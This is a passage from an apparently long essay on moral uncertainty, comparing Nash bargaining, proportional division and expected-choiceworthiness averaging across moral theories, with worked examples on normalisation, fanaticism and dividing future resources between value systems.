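Nick Bostrom and others proposed that someone who is unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain and vote, but they left its workings vague. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves set voting aside and make the bargaining precise with the weighted Nash solution. The person should choose the option that maximises

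(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

where u is the value of the option on each theory, d is the value of the disagreement point on that theory, and p is her confidence in the theory.

This method doesn't require a common unit. It also gives the same answer if she splits one theory into two identical ones and divides her confidence between them. The simpler policy of following whichever theory she finds most likely can give a different answer after the split, because the theory she split may no longer come first.

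With two options and a disagreement point that gives each theory its worst result, the method has her mix the options in proportion to her confidence, so r equals w again. The method does better when there is a good compromise. Suppose one option is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 and 1, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves show that the method selects the third option whenever her confidence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. She then loses 0.3 whichever theory is right, compared with 0.5 if she tossed a fair coin between the other two.

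The disagreement point is the outcome if bargaining between a person's moral theories fails, and it is unclear what that outcome would be. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves consider several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, a lottery weighted by the person's confidence in each theory, and doing nothing.

One of their examples shows what can go wrong. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether animals matter morally. He can fund cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism, or the eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans. A fourth applicant wants to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals in the hope of curing migraine.

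| Project | Value if all sentient creatures matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments should make no difference, since cash transfers are better on both theories. Suppose Abdullah is equally confident in the two theories and takes the worst result for each as the disagreement point. Without the rat experiments, that point is 10 and 0. Disease eradication has a product of 5 × 9 = 45 and cash transfers have a product of 0, so he should fund disease eradication. With the rat experiments, the point is −50 and 0. Cash transfers now have a product of 60 × 10 = 600 and disease eradication only 65 × 9 = 585, so an absurd proposal has changed his decision. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves suggest setting the disagreement point without options that are worse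 than some other option on every theory. That solves this problem, but so would other disagreement points.

### How decisions are grouped

More seriously, the result depends on which decisions the person considers together. In another example, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die. She must also decide whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She is equally confident in total utilitarianism, which slightly favours killing one and strongly favours preventing extinction, and in a common-sense theory that slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes killing.

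| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the two decisions separately, then under this method she should toss a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, so the average result is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as a single decision, she should let two die and give the money to prevent extinction, which is worth 9 on both. On a scale from 0 for each theory's worst result to 1 for its best, grouping the decisions raises the value from 0.50 to 0.95.

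Cotton-Barratt and Greaves object that nobody can consider all the decisions of a lifetime at once, and that any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. The same problem arises between groups of people. In the earlier model of near and distant resources, separate Nash bargains over the two kinds would give each side half of each, and both would retain 0.50. A single bargain over everything would let them swap, and both would retain 0.99. Groups, however, may be able to negotiate about everything together, so for them the problem is mainly a reason to do that.

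### Coins and small probabilities

Many people torn between charities for poor people and charities for animals want to split their money. The method supports this if both theories are linear and the disagreement point gives each its worst result. Oddly, it gives equal support to tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner, because each theory assigns the same expected value to both options. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin. Perhaps these people's theories have diminishing returns after all, or perhaps the wish to split is a mistake.

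The method offers some protection against fanaticism, in which a theory with enormous stakes dominates a decision even though the person barely believes it. Multiplying all of a theory's values by a million does not change which option is chosen. But some disagreement points can remove this protection. Suppose a person is 99 per cent confident in a theory that favours option A and 1 per cent confident in one that favours option B. Suppose also that the disagreement point is as good as A on the unlikely theory but, on the likely theory, is worse than B by more than 99 times the difference between A and B. The formula Cotton-Barratt and Greaves derive then selects B outright, because a breakdown would be so bad on the likely theory that its representative concedes everything.

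In a 2019 draft, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively judged the bargaining method inferior to at least one way of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which averages an option's value across theories. In the published version, they call it an open question which method is better.

### A share of resources for each theory

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a different disagreement point. They begin with a case called Torn Up, in which Jane wants to give away her fortune but is torn between two theories, one of which tells her to pay for deworming pills for distant children and the other to support local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her confidence in each theory. They point out that some large donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, seem to do something similar.

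To show how this differs from averaging, they suppose that Jane is 60 per cent confident in the theory that favours deworming and 40 per cent confident in the other. Each theory considers a dollar for its preferred cause five times as valuable as a dollar for the other cause. If a fraction retained of 0 means giving nothing and 1 means giving everything to the theory's preferred cause, the rules compare as follows:

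| Rule | Share for deworming | Retained on the deworming theory | Retained on the soup-kitchen theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average across theories | 100 per cent | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Proportional division | 60 per cent | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Weighted Nash, with nothing given if talks fail | 65 per cent | 0.72 | 0.48 |

Averaging assumes that the theories share a unit. If they do, giving everything to deworming retains 0.68 on average and proportional division retains 0.62. By dividing proportionally, Jane gives up a little expected value to avoid a very poor result if the soup-kitchen theory is right.

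Kaczmarek and colleagues call their full proposal Moral Marketplace Theory. It starts with proportional division, which gives each theory's representative a share of the person's resources, and the representatives can then trade their shares. If they have several mutually beneficial deals to choose from, they adopt the Nash solution. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* set out an earlier version of the idea in 2022.

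Trade matters most when the theories would otherwise work against each other. In a case called Procreation, Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which tells her to fund fertility treatment, and antinatalism, which holds that it is wrong to create people and tells her to fund contraception. Both theories also see some value in bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the values are

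Utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

Antinatalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

An even split between fertility and contraception is worth 0 on both theories because the effects cancel out. The representatives therefore agree to spend everything on bed nets, which is worth 3 on both. This is the same kind of deal as Ord's swap of opposing political donations for gifts to Oxfam. Trade reduces the loss from 100 to 70 per cent of what either theory could have achieved.

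Many choices can't be divided like money. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory's representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the person's confidence in that theory. The representatives can make deals before the draw. In one example, rising floodwater threatens ten giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Jane can save all the giraffes, all the canaries, or six giraffes and 12 canaries. She is equally confident in a theory that values all the animals equally and in one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Without a deal, the lottery is worth 15 out of 20 on the egalitarian theory and 7.5 out of 10 on the other. Saving some of each is worth 18 and 9, so both representatives accept it, and the retained fraction rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

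The lottery is less attractive when no deal is possible. Suppose someone can push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. She is 90 per cent confident that this would violate his rights and 10 per cent confident that she ought to do it. The lottery gives her a 10 per cent chance of having to push him. One of the three writers finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose the option the lottery would most likely select. She then leaves the man alone, but this method is close to majority rule. If she faced a hundred such choices separately, a theory in which she was 40 per cent confident might never determine what she does.

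Kaczmarek and colleagues also answer the objection about grouping. They argue that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both her choices together, so she should treat them as one, but nobody can decide on a plan for every situation in the rest of her life. This gives a principled answer in Jenny's case, but also makes the right decision depend on how complicated a plan a person can hold in mind. Two people with identical beliefs and choices might therefore have to act differently.

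A more basic worry is that the proposal assumes what it should explain. Even if a theory's influence should grow with one's confidence in it, it doesn't follow that the theory should own a proportional share of one's resources. In the weighted Nash solution, confidence instead determines bargaining power, and the resulting division need not be proportional. The intuition about Torn Up gives the ownership rule some support, but the case for the rule is stronger between people, who may have a right to what they own, than between theories, which aren't wronged by being ignored.

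### What people consider the best compromise

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people prefer the Nash solution or the largest sum. Adults in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three groups of equal size by different amounts, for example by making medical visits cheaper or adding years to people's lives. Participants chose the proposal they thought was the best compromise.

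In one scenario, one proposal would save the three groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another would save each group $51. The first proposal has the larger sum, $203 against $153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

The main experiment used benefits of 1, 51 or 101 units. Some participants saw a chart whose largest area marked the proposal with the largest sum, some saw a three-dimensional chart whose largest volume marked the proposal with the largest product, and others saw both charts or neither. Each condition had 102 participants. The researchers collected 216 answers per condition to scenarios where different proposals had the largest sum and the largest product, and 132 to scenarios where the same proposal had both.

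| Charts | Chose the Nash proposal when the rules disagreed | Chose the largest sum when they disagreed | Chose the shared answer when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76 per cent | 12 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Volume | 67 per cent | 18 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Both | 73 per cent | 11 per cent | 76 per cent |
| None | 54 per cent | 17 per cent | 42 per cent |

Random guessing would produce 33 per cent in every cell. The preference for Nash was strong even among people who saw only the area chart, which should have nudged them towards the sum. Moore and colleagues also compared Nash with maximising the benefit to the worst-off group and with a version of the sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the Nash proposal wherever it differed from these alternatives.

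This is good evidence that people don't simply add up benefits when they look for a compromise, but weaker evidence that they multiply them. Without charts, participants chose the shared answer only 42 per cent of the time, so many probably found the numbers hard to use. The phrase "best compromise" may also have led them to favour proposals that gave something to everyone.

The product also depends on the starting point from which benefits are measured. In the scenario above, if each group already had benefits worth $100 and people multiplied the totals, the proposal with the larger sum would also have the larger product, at about 4.1 million against 3.4 million. The experiment therefore tests a starting point along with a rule, and groups dividing the future might dispute the starting point.

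The two rules often give the same result. Their results differed in only 0.8 per cent of the possible scenarios with benefits of 1, 51 or 101, but in about 17 per cent of those with random benefits between 1 and 101. In three existing collections of moral and social judgements, Moore and colleagues found rates of 15, 1 and 0.7 per cent. None of these cases resembles a division of galaxies between moral views, where one group's best outcome may be worthless to another.

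### Bargains before and after people become rich

The rules take each group's values and the available resources as given, but both can change as a society grows richer. Take a linear group and a group with the bounded curve y/(y + K), where y is the number of star systems it gets and K is one star system. If they have R star systems to divide and would get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives the bounded group

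y = √(K² + KR) − K

| Star systems to divide | Bounded group's share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 per cent |
| 1 | 41 per cent |
| 100 | 9 per cent |
| 10,000 | 1 per cent |

When resources are scarce, the bounded group is still on the nearly straight part of its curve, so it bargains almost like a linear group. Suppose the two groups settle at that stage and apply the same percentages to everything they acquire later. Once they have 10,000 star systems, the linear group retains 0.51. A later bargain would have given it 0.99 and left the bounded group only about 0.01 worse off. By then the mistake is hard to correct, because the old percentages have become the disagreement point and the linear group may have nothing to offer in return. The groups could have avoided this by agreeing in advance that the bounded group would get most of the first hundred star systems and the linear group nearly everything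 after that.

Delay can instead increase a group's loss if values change. Forethought suggests that enormous wealth might shift people's attention to whichever of their preferences are slowest to reach a limit, including selfish ones. If the square-root group in the main example became linear before the bargain, the Nash solution would give each group half, and the original linear group would lose 0.50 instead of 0.33. If the square-root group became linear after the bargain, it would have a third of the resource and retain only 0.33 by its new standards. A group that had settled for 1 per cent would retain 0.01. People with linear views therefore have a reason to settle before other people's wants grow, and those other people have a reason to insist on a right to renegotiate.

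The balance of power can change too. Before an evenly matched contest for the whole resource, the linear and square-root groups could agree on a split worth 0.63 to the linear group and 0.61 to the square-root group. Once either group has won, it can keep everything without the other's consent, so it has no reason to bargain.

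## Averaging across moral theories and the problem of fanaticism

Bargaining can divide resources without a common unit of value, but it doesn't give a single figure for how much value a compromise loses. To get one, a person who is unsure which moral theory is right has to average the losses on each theory. An earlier example had a compromise that retained 0.95 on a theory in which she was 60 per cent confident and 0.30 on one in which she was 40 per cent confident. The average was 0.69, on the assumption that the step from extinction to the best feasible future matters equally on both theories. If it matters ten times as much on the less likely theory, the average is

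(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 10) = 0.38

If it matters ten times as much on the more likely theory, the average is 0.91. The overall loss can therefore be 9 per cent or 62 per cent for the same compromise and beliefs. The choice of scale matters less when the losses on the two theories are similar, because the average always lies between them.

### Expected choiceworthiness and my favourite theory

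MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should average across theories whenever the theories share a scale. Each theory gives an option a degree of *choiceworthiness*, which measures how strongly the theory favours it. The *expected choiceworthiness* of an option A is

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

where each p is the person's confidence in a theory and each CW is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. She should choose the option with the highest total.

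The main argument for this rule is that people already average this way when they are unsure about facts. Suppose Sophie is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons in the relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If factual and moral doubt called for different rules, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find bizarre.

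The simplest rival is *my favourite theory*, the rule that people should follow whichever theory they are most confident in. It needs no common scale, but as the previous section mentioned, its advice can change when someone splits one theory into two. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two versions count as one theory if a person is certain they will never give her different advice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer with the case of Tracy, who is 98 per cent confident in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She divides this confidence equally among 98 versions, which differ on how much more and so occasionally give different advice. Each version gets 1 per cent, while utilitarianism gets the remaining 2 per cent. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, and she has to follow it even when all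 98 versions of prioritarianism recommend against what it advises.

Tracy could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right. This solves the problem of splitting, but it still ignores how much is at stake. In another of the book's cases, Susan must choose between three medicines and is evenly divided about whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Let a slight wrong count as −1 and an extreme wrong as −100:

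| | Chimpanzees don't matter | Chimpanzees matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine A | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| Medicine B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Medicine C | −100 | 0 | −50 |

Medicine B seems the obvious choice, even though it is certain to be slightly wrong. Someone who follows her favourite theory, or picks the option most likely to be right, can never choose it. Many moral compromises are like medicine B, since they are not the best option under any theory but are never much worse than the best.

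### Three theories and two options

MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much the choice of scale can affect decisions between possible futures. They imagine someone who is equally confident in three versions of utilitarianism. One is linear, one limits both how good and how bad things can get, and one limits only how good they can get. All three are scaled so that extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1.

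| | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

On average, a guaranteed common-sense utopia is as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 47 per cent chance of extinction. The person then has to choose between two policies:

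| | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5 per cent | 90 per cent | 5 per cent | 0 |
| Upside-focused | 70 per cent | 0 | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |

Multiplying each probability by the value of the outcome gives the expected value of each policy:

| | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
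|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 | −333 |

The safety-focused policy wins easily, but almost the whole gap comes from the theory that is bounded above only. The person would still prefer this policy if her confidence in that theory were as low as about 1 in 5,300, with the rest divided equally between the other two theories.

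### Ways to put theories on a common scale

The result depends on the assumption that the three theories agree about how much better the best feasible future is than extinction. A rule like this, which puts theories on a common scale, is called a *normalisation*, and there are many others. Five of them give the following results for the same numbers, with extinction at 0. The units differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

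| What the theories are assumed to agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The gap between the worst and best futures (range) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| The typical spread of values (variance), if the four outcomes are equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Whatever each pair of theories seems to agree on | 167 | 1,667 |

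All but the first rule favour the upside-focused policy, though mostly by small margins.

*Range normalisation* treats the distance from the worst outcome to the best as equal on every theory, which gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly all options into two groups. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine someone who is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible act saves ten billion lives and the worst condemns ten billion people to agony. She is 1 per cent confident in an absolutist theory on which every lie is about as wrong as anything can be. Under range normalisation, a single lie is about as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one. The method therefore implies that she shouldn't lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her confidence in absolutism falls to 0.000001 per cent.

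*Variance normalisation* rescales each theory's values by how widely they are spread. It subtracts the theory's average value across all outcomes from each value, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from that average. The absolutist theory puts nearly everything at one extreme or the other, so its values are widely spread relative to its range, and the rule shrinks them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that this is the best way to give equally likely theories an equal say when there is no fact about how they compare.

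What counts as an equal say still depends on which outcomes are included and how likely each is assumed to be. In the table above, where all four outcomes are equally likely, variance normalisation favours the upside-focused policy. Under MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumptions, it slightly favours the safety-focused one. They recommend using the same normalisation for every decision, because rules that consider only the options currently available can lead people to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

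*Pairwise comparison* puts two theories on a common scale by matching their values where their content suggests they should be equal. Twice as much suffering is twice as bad on both the linear theory and the theory that is bounded only above, so it is natural to suppose that suffering is equally bad on both. The table gave the worst future a value of −1 on the linear theory and −10,000 on the other, so all the linear theory's values have to be multiplied by 10,000. The two bounded theories are the same for everything better than extinction, so their values can stay as they are. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the linear theory and 1 on each of the others.

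The result doesn't depend much on starting with suffering. If all three theories instead assign the same value to common-sense utopia, the linear theory's values are multiplied by 8,000, and the upside-focused policy wins by 1,267 to 134. But other pairs of theories may have no natural point at which to match them. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, someone is unsure whether to rank populations by total or average welfare. If the two theories are scaled to match in a world with one person, total welfare will decide nearly every real choice, because in a world of billions, a change that affects everyone alters the total far more than the average. If they are scaled to match in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average welfare will decide instead.

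A discovery in astronomy makes it harder to accept rules that scale moral theories by the value of the best or worst feasible future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity might affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear theory, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If that future's value were still set at 1, a fixed improvement, such as a flourishing society around one star, would have less than a billionth of its former weight, while on a theory with a low limit on value it would keep its weight. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it absurd that a linear theory should become almost irrelevant because the universe turned out to be bigger. Variance normalisation avoids this only if the discovery doesn't change the distribution of outcomes.

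The same objection applies to any average of retained fractions, since these also put the best feasible future at 1. Suppose a compromise retains 0.10 on the linear theory and 0.99 on each of the bounded ones, and nobody creates anything bad. The plain average is 0.69, but the average using the weights from the pairwise comparison is 0.10. MacAskill and Moorhouse tentatively conclude that linear theories should usually count for more than bounded ones when all the options are better than extinction. If they are right, the overall loss from a compromise will be close to the loss on the linear theories, which is often the largest.

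### When a high-stakes theory takes over

Averaging is vulnerable to *fanaticism*, in which an unlikely theory determines the choice because its stakes are enormous. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. A person in the right room will die without help, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are trapped in the left room. The robot's designers are 99 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory, which favours the left room because going there saves two people in expectation. They are 1 per cent confident in a theory of strict duties, which favours helping the person known to be in danger.

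| | Utilitarian theory | Duty theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

With these numbers, the robot goes right, and it would do so whenever the designers' confidence in the duty theory exceeded about 1 in 9,000. But the figures were chosen to make the point, and a different normalisation could reverse the result. If the stakes in the choice of room were equally high under both theories, the robot would go left.

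Normalisation is harder when a theory treats something as infinitely wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does slight harm. He is almost certain that he should lie, but he has a little confidence in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If the lie has a value of minus infinity on that theory, its average value is also minus infinity. But Doug should also have a little confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting the ten people die. Both options then have an average value of minus infinity, so averaging cannot rank them.

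Jacob Ross suggests either accepting the strange advice or having no confidence in such theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject both options. It would be overconfident to rule out absolutist views completely, because serious philosophers, including Immanuel Kant on some readings, have held them. They instead point out that the same problem arises with factual uncertainty, for example if there is a tiny chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect one solution to work for both problems, but admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory one.

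They also suggest that the theories might agree about how wrong lying is rather than about the value of a life. Absolutism would then value saving a life infinitely less than utilitarianism does. If Doug thinks this comparison has even a small chance of being right, it can outweigh absolutism, and he should lie. This answer is sensible, but it depends on how likely Doug thinks each comparison is.

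There is also a case for letting high stakes count. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves describe someone who is 60 per cent confident that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. If she only slightly prefers the taste of meat, she should probably avoid it. A utilitarian with a small doubt about killing one person for a somewhat better result may also be right to refuse. It is hard to say where this reasonable caution ends and fanaticism begins. It is also not obvious that every theory should have equal influence. Andrew Sepielli, a critic of range normalisation, points out that fairness is owed to people and not to theories, so if more is at stake under one theory, a scale that looks fair may misrepresent that theory.

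### Rules that limit domination

Szabo and colleagues give a precise definition of this kind of fanaticism. A rule is *k-fanatical* if, whatever theories and options a person starts with, someone could add theories with a total confidence of at most k that would decide the ranking on their own, against the ranking of the original theories. They prove that averaging is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5, however small. They then propose two alternatives:

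- **The trimmed average** ignores the theories that rate an option highest and lowest, up to a total confidence of k at each end, and averages the rest. Theories with a total confidence of k or less can't take over, but theories with slightly more still can.
- **The median** ranks options by the middle rating, once ratings are weighted by confidence. No group of theories with less than half of the total confidence can take over.

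With a 10 per cent trim, the firefighting robot ignores the duty theory and goes left. It also goes left if it uses the median. But in the two-policy example, a 10 per cent trim changes nothing, because the person is one third confident in the theory that gives the −333 value. The median value is 0.77 for the safety-focused policy and 0.60 for the upside-focused one.

Under the median, a theory with more than half of the confidence decides everything, however high the stakes are on the others. Szabo and colleagues therefore suggest that a moderate trim may be best. The median can also stay the same when a compromise gets better on one theory and no worse on the rest. Suppose a person is equally confident in three theories, on which a compromise retains 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Raising the 0.1 to 0.4 without reducing the other two leaves the median at 0.5, so the rule gives no reason to make the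 change. Both alternatives still need a common scale, since they compare the ratings of different theories.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) explores voting rules for artificial agents that make a series of decisions. In *Nash voting* (distinct from the Nash bargaining solution), every theory gets the same budget of votes to distribute across the decisions, and the agent weights the votes by its confidence in each theory. This stops a theory from gaining influence by using larger numbers. But a theory can put all its votes on an option it only slightly prefers, so an excellent compromise that is no theory's favourite may never win. A theory also gains no influence when its stakes rise. The paper's other method normalises each theory's preferences by their variance and uses these directly as votes. This avoids both problems because theories can no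 longer vote tactically.

### How averaging divides resources

Averaging can be harsh on theories that compete for the same resources. Suppose a person has confidence p in a linear theory and 1 − p in another linear theory, and neither sees any value in what the other wants. If getting everything is worth S on the first theory and 1 on the second, and the first gets a share r, the average is

pSr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

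This changes at a constant rate as r increases, so the best share is either everything or nothing, unless the two theories are exactly balanced. If p is 1 per cent and S is 1,000, all the resources go to the unlikely theory, because 0.01 × 1,000 is more than 0.99, and none go to the theory in which the person is 99 per cent confident. The weighted Nash bargain would give that theory 99 per cent of the resources.

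The outcome is less extreme if the more likely theory has diminishing returns. Suppose a share x is worth √x on that theory, the person is 99 per cent confident in it, and the rival linear theory again has stakes S times as high.

| S | Retained on the likely theory | Retained on the unlikely linear theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Weighted Nash, for any S | 0.99 | 0.02 |

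A theory that needs very few resources can do well even under averaging. If the likely theory's value follows the bounded curve x/(x + K) with K at one millionth, a millionth of all resources brings it halfway to its limit. It then retains more than 0.99 of its maximum value when S is 1,000 and about 0.90 when S is a million, but it gets nothing once S exceeds about 100 million. Fanaticism therefore threatens a compromise most when the theories need large amounts of the same resources, which is also when trade helps least.

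The Nash solution limits this kind of domination, although some disagreement points still let an unlikely theory determine the choice. It is equivalent to averaging the logarithm of each theory's gain over the disagreement point, so multiplying a theory's values by a constant only adds the same amount to every option's score. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves regard resistance to fanaticism as the best reason to prefer bargaining to averaging, but they are not certain that fanaticism is always a mistake.

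### Tiny chances of vast value

A person who is certain of one moral theory can still face another kind of fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of enormous value outweighs a guaranteed good outcome. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

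Each exchange looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory about the value of gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness.** However good a guaranteed outcome is, an arbitrarily small chance of some finite but much larger gain is better.
- **Timidity.** At some point, no increase in the size of a gain, however large, makes up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
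- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness. The chain of exchanges is an argument for it, because someone who wants to stop must either refuse an exchange that seems clearly worthwhile or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity can also make the best choice depend on events remote in space and time that nobody can affect, and that it often requires extreme risk aversion. Even timid theories can recommend some long shots.

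Recklessness conflicts with principles that seem just as secure. A reckless person can construct a gamble, like the one with infinite expected value described earlier, whose prizes grow so fast as their probabilities shrink that she would trade any prize she won for a new ticket. She should also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can build an extremely good utopia or keep looking for a way to create infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search and continue until they are certain that infinite value is impossible.

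This might make little difference today. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that helping civilisation survive and flourish may be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value. The two aims conflict when people divide the resources of space, because a galaxy used to search for infinite value can't also be used for a utopia.

The two kinds of fanaticism are connected. Suppose a person and all the theories she has any confidence in rank gambles by expected value, and she prefers A to B whenever some theory does and none disagrees. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, her own values must then be a weighted sum of the theories' values:

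u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

where every weight α is greater than 0. If even one theory has no upper limit on value, the sum has none either, so she must be reckless. A normalisation can make that theory's weight very small but not zero. For example, let one theory have a limit of 1 and a weight of 0.99, and let a linear theory have a weight of 0.01. A one-in-a-million chance of a future worth more than about 100 million on the linear theory is then better than anything the bounded theory could offer, if the future would be worthless on the bounded theory and the alternative worthless on the linear one. This can't happen if the best feasible future is fixed at 1 on both theories and nothing better is possible. It becomes a danger when there is some chance of obtaining far more resources than anyone expects.

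Beckstead and Thomas note that my favourite theory avoids this result, but only by giving up expected value and the principle about unanimous theories. They also consider it reasonable to become more confident in non-transitivity, though they don't favour it themselves. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a simpler response in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), arguing that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox, as they have done for most of history. That would spare the person on her deathbed, but it creates a problem for measuring compromise. The scale from extinction to the best feasible future comes from gambles over enormous values, and if decision theory fails for such gambles, it is unclear what a retained fraction of 0.5 means.

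### Trading influence over large and small worlds

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention an argument against giving linear theories so much weight. In it, moral theories could bargain over which of them will decide what happens, and they would do so before anyone knows how large the world is. A linear theory has the most at stake in large worlds, where its decisions can produce the most value. A theory about personal conduct, such as one that forbids lying, applies to the same number of choices by each person however large the world is. Both could gain if the linear theory gave up influence in small worlds in exchange for more influence in large ones.

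Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, and the large one has 1,000 times the resources of the small one. On the linear theory, control of the large world is worth 1,000 and control of the small one is worth 1. On the theory about conduct, control of either world is worth 1. If each theory had half of the influence in both worlds, each would get half of the value possible by its own standard. A compromise could instead give the theory about conduct all the influence in the small world and 10 per cent in the large one. The linear theory would then get about 90 per cent of the value possible by its standard, and the theory about conduct would get 55 per cent.

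If the world turns out to be the small one, the linear theory has no influence. Someone who accepts the argument and thinks that our world is small compared with what was possible should therefore give less weight to linear theories, even though the most is at stake under those theories. This also reverses the odd result about astronomy, since discovering a larger universe would give linear theories more influence instead of less.

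But the bargain is imaginary, and people may doubt that it should bind anyone who already knows what the world is like. Its terms also depend on which worlds are considered possible. Twenty billion galaxies are few compared with an infinite universe but many compared with a single solar system. If infinite worlds are possible, a linear theory might give up all its influence in finite worlds in return for control of the infinite ones. People who were sure that their world was finite could then ignore the linear theory, but anyone with doubts would have to decide how much of their resources to devote to the chance that it was infinite. Some theories might give size even more weight than a linear theory does, and could outbid it for the largest worlds.

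## What share each view would hold, and the estimates offered so far

A group with a linear view keeps a share of the possible value roughly equal to its share of resources, so its loss depends on how many other people want the same galaxies. If everyone came to agree about what matters, nobody would need a compromise. Estimating the loss therefore requires forecasting whether people will keep disagreeing and how much each group will own when they divide the resources.

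### Whether disagreement will last

Forethought asks whether, under good conditions, most people with power would discover the correct moral view and act on it. A surprising number of people who read its drafts expected this. If they are right, even a dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future.

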